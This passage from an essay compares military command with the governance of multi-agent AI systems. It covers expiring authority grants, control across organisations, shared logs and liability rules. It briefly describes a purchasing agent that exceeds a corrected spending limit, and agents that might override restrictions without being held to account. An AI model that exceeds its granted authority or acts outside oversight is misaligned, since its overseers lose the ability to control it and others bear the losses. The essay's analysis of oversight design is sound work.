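A division can give authority to its 2nd Brigade because the brigade will still exist tomorrow. A grant of authority to an agent should name its expiry time, the running copy, the task and the person who owns the agent. When the company reassigns the agent, the old grant should end. Otherwise an agent that moves from security to cost control could keep the right to isolate servers.

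Easy reassignment helps when agents fail. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, describes a group of drones that each map one part of an area. If a drone is lost, its part stays unmapped. In a "self-healing" swarm, the remaining drones divide the lost drone's part among themselves. The article argues that the first group is best understood as many agents with their own goals, and the self-healing swarm as one collective agent.

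If we count the swarm as one agent, O(map the area) has one member and the swarm has exclusive authority. But this hides what happens inside the swarm, where two drones may both fly to the blank part or each leave it to the other. A company can reasonably give authority to a whole team of agents, but it still needs rules for dividing the work within the team.

### No common superior

A commander can be accountable for everything under his command because each unit has a known place in a chain of command. Agents from several organisations have no such chain. Gradient Institute's report of August 2026 sorts deployments by the rules that all the interacting agents have in common, and works out who can apply each control:

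| Common rules | Who can act | What nobody can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | It can log every hand-over, test the whole system together and shut down any agent | Little, though people may lack the time to review everything |
| Several organisations share an agreement | Each controls its own agents. The agreement can require common definitions, joint tests and incident reports, and a shared platform can keep a common log and pause activity | Inspect or stop another member's agents |
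| None | Each organisation can restrict its own agents, distrust all others and adopt voluntary standards | Issue identities to every agent, or order them all to stop |

The first row resembles a national force and the second a military coalition. The last row has no good military equivalent. Coalition partners know each other, exchange liaison officers and expect to work together again, but an agent on the open internet may deal with a stranger for two seconds and never meet it again under the same name.

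A company can be in a lower row of the table than it thinks. Gradient Institute warns that a customer service system built for people changes category when a customer sends an AI agent instead. This can happen without anyone at the company approving or noticing it.

One of Gradient Institute's examples illustrates this loss of control. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A manager could cancel an order made inside one company, but here the supplier may already have shipped the servers, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period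 would have given the manager time to cancel.

Finding out who caused a loss is also harder across companies, because each company's logs end at its own boundary. Gradient Institute recommends a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, with each company signing the record of its own agents' actions. The signature stops a company from changing its account later, but it doesn't prove that the account is true. Even with a perfect log, it may not be possible to identify a culprit, because harm can come from many actions that were each reasonable.

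The law has trouble with such cases too. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes an agent built by company X that hands work to an agent built by Y, which calls one built by Z. No person chose this combination. She argues that three established legal doctrines fit it badly:

- **Component parts.** Product liability law distinguishes the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product, and it assumes that the parts are fixed in advance. X's agent chose its parts while it was running, so it is unclear whether X is the assembler.
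- **Respondeat superior.** An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work, because the employer authorised the work. X may not have authorised the use of Z's agent or even known about it.
- **Joint tortfeasors.** Several wrongdoers can share liability for one harm, but a court needs evidence of what each contributed, and most systems don't record what passes between agents.

A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which of the three companies loses this defence, but on the wording she quotes, all of them could. She also raises the harder question of how they should divide liability.

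Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs at every hand-over, identities that link each agent to its developer, and an explicit rule for dividing liability. The rule affects how much a victim recovers. Suppose a customer loses $300,000, a court finds X 20 percent at fault, Y 30 percent and Z 50 percent, and Z is bankrupt. If each company pays only for its own share, the customer recovers $150,000. If each is liable for the whole loss, X and Y must cover all $300,000 between them. Her third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent, X, is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise.

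That presumption is the closest of the three to military command because it gives the victim one party to approach first. But a commander can inspect his units and refuse to use them, while X may have sold its agent to a customer who connected it to Y and Z. By military logic, the presumption should fall on whoever could have limited which agents took part, which will often be the company that deployed the coordinating agent.

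Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that responsibility belongs to the system as a whole rather than to individual agents, because agents that each behave well can still produce a bad result together. They are right to look for failures in the whole system, but a victim needs to know whom to sue, so a company still has to name a person who answers for the system.

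### What to copy from armed forces

The best argument for the military comparison is that agents and soldiers fail in similar ways. Gradient Institute cites a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. Coordination failures were also prominent in the US Army's older friendly-fire cases. The two studies measured different things, but in both settings capable actors did harm because they misunderstood each other. GitHub's engineers similarly attributed the failures of agents that pass work on in ordinary prose to "missing structure, not model capability". Boundaries, default owners and rules about whom to ask provide structure that works for both people and programs.

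Ordinary organisations use many of the same practices as military units, so the case for using them with AI agents does not depend on anything specific to war. Gradient Institute lists several that also apply to agents, including minimal permissions, a second party to approve serious actions, and audit trails.

Much of an army's structure exists because of human limits. An officer can supervise only a few subordinates and can't be in two places at once, so he has to delegate. Agents have different limits. Anthropic notes that explaining a task to another agent takes about as many tokens as doing it. If each takes 10,000 tokens, delegating doubles the total, so it is wasteful for small tasks unless time is short. Gradient Institute calls management structures designed for people a reasonable starting point, but leaves open whether agents will need different ones.

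Armies also rely on officers facing consequences for their decisions. An officer who fires into a no-fire area in self-defence knows he may have to justify it to an inquiry. Dismissal and lawsuits do not deter an agent, and its failures can spread faster than a person can step in. If a company copied the self-defence exception without the inquiry, its agents could override restrictions as officers can, but without the accountability that makes officers careful.

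It helps to know what makes a military rule work before copying it. A boundary between units depends on an accurate map and on each unit staying on its side, and software can provide the map and keep agents within their boundaries. Trusting a commander to use discretion depends on experience, reputation and the prospect of punishment. A company that gives agents discretion has to replace these with tests beforehand, monitoring during the action and a named person who answers for the result.
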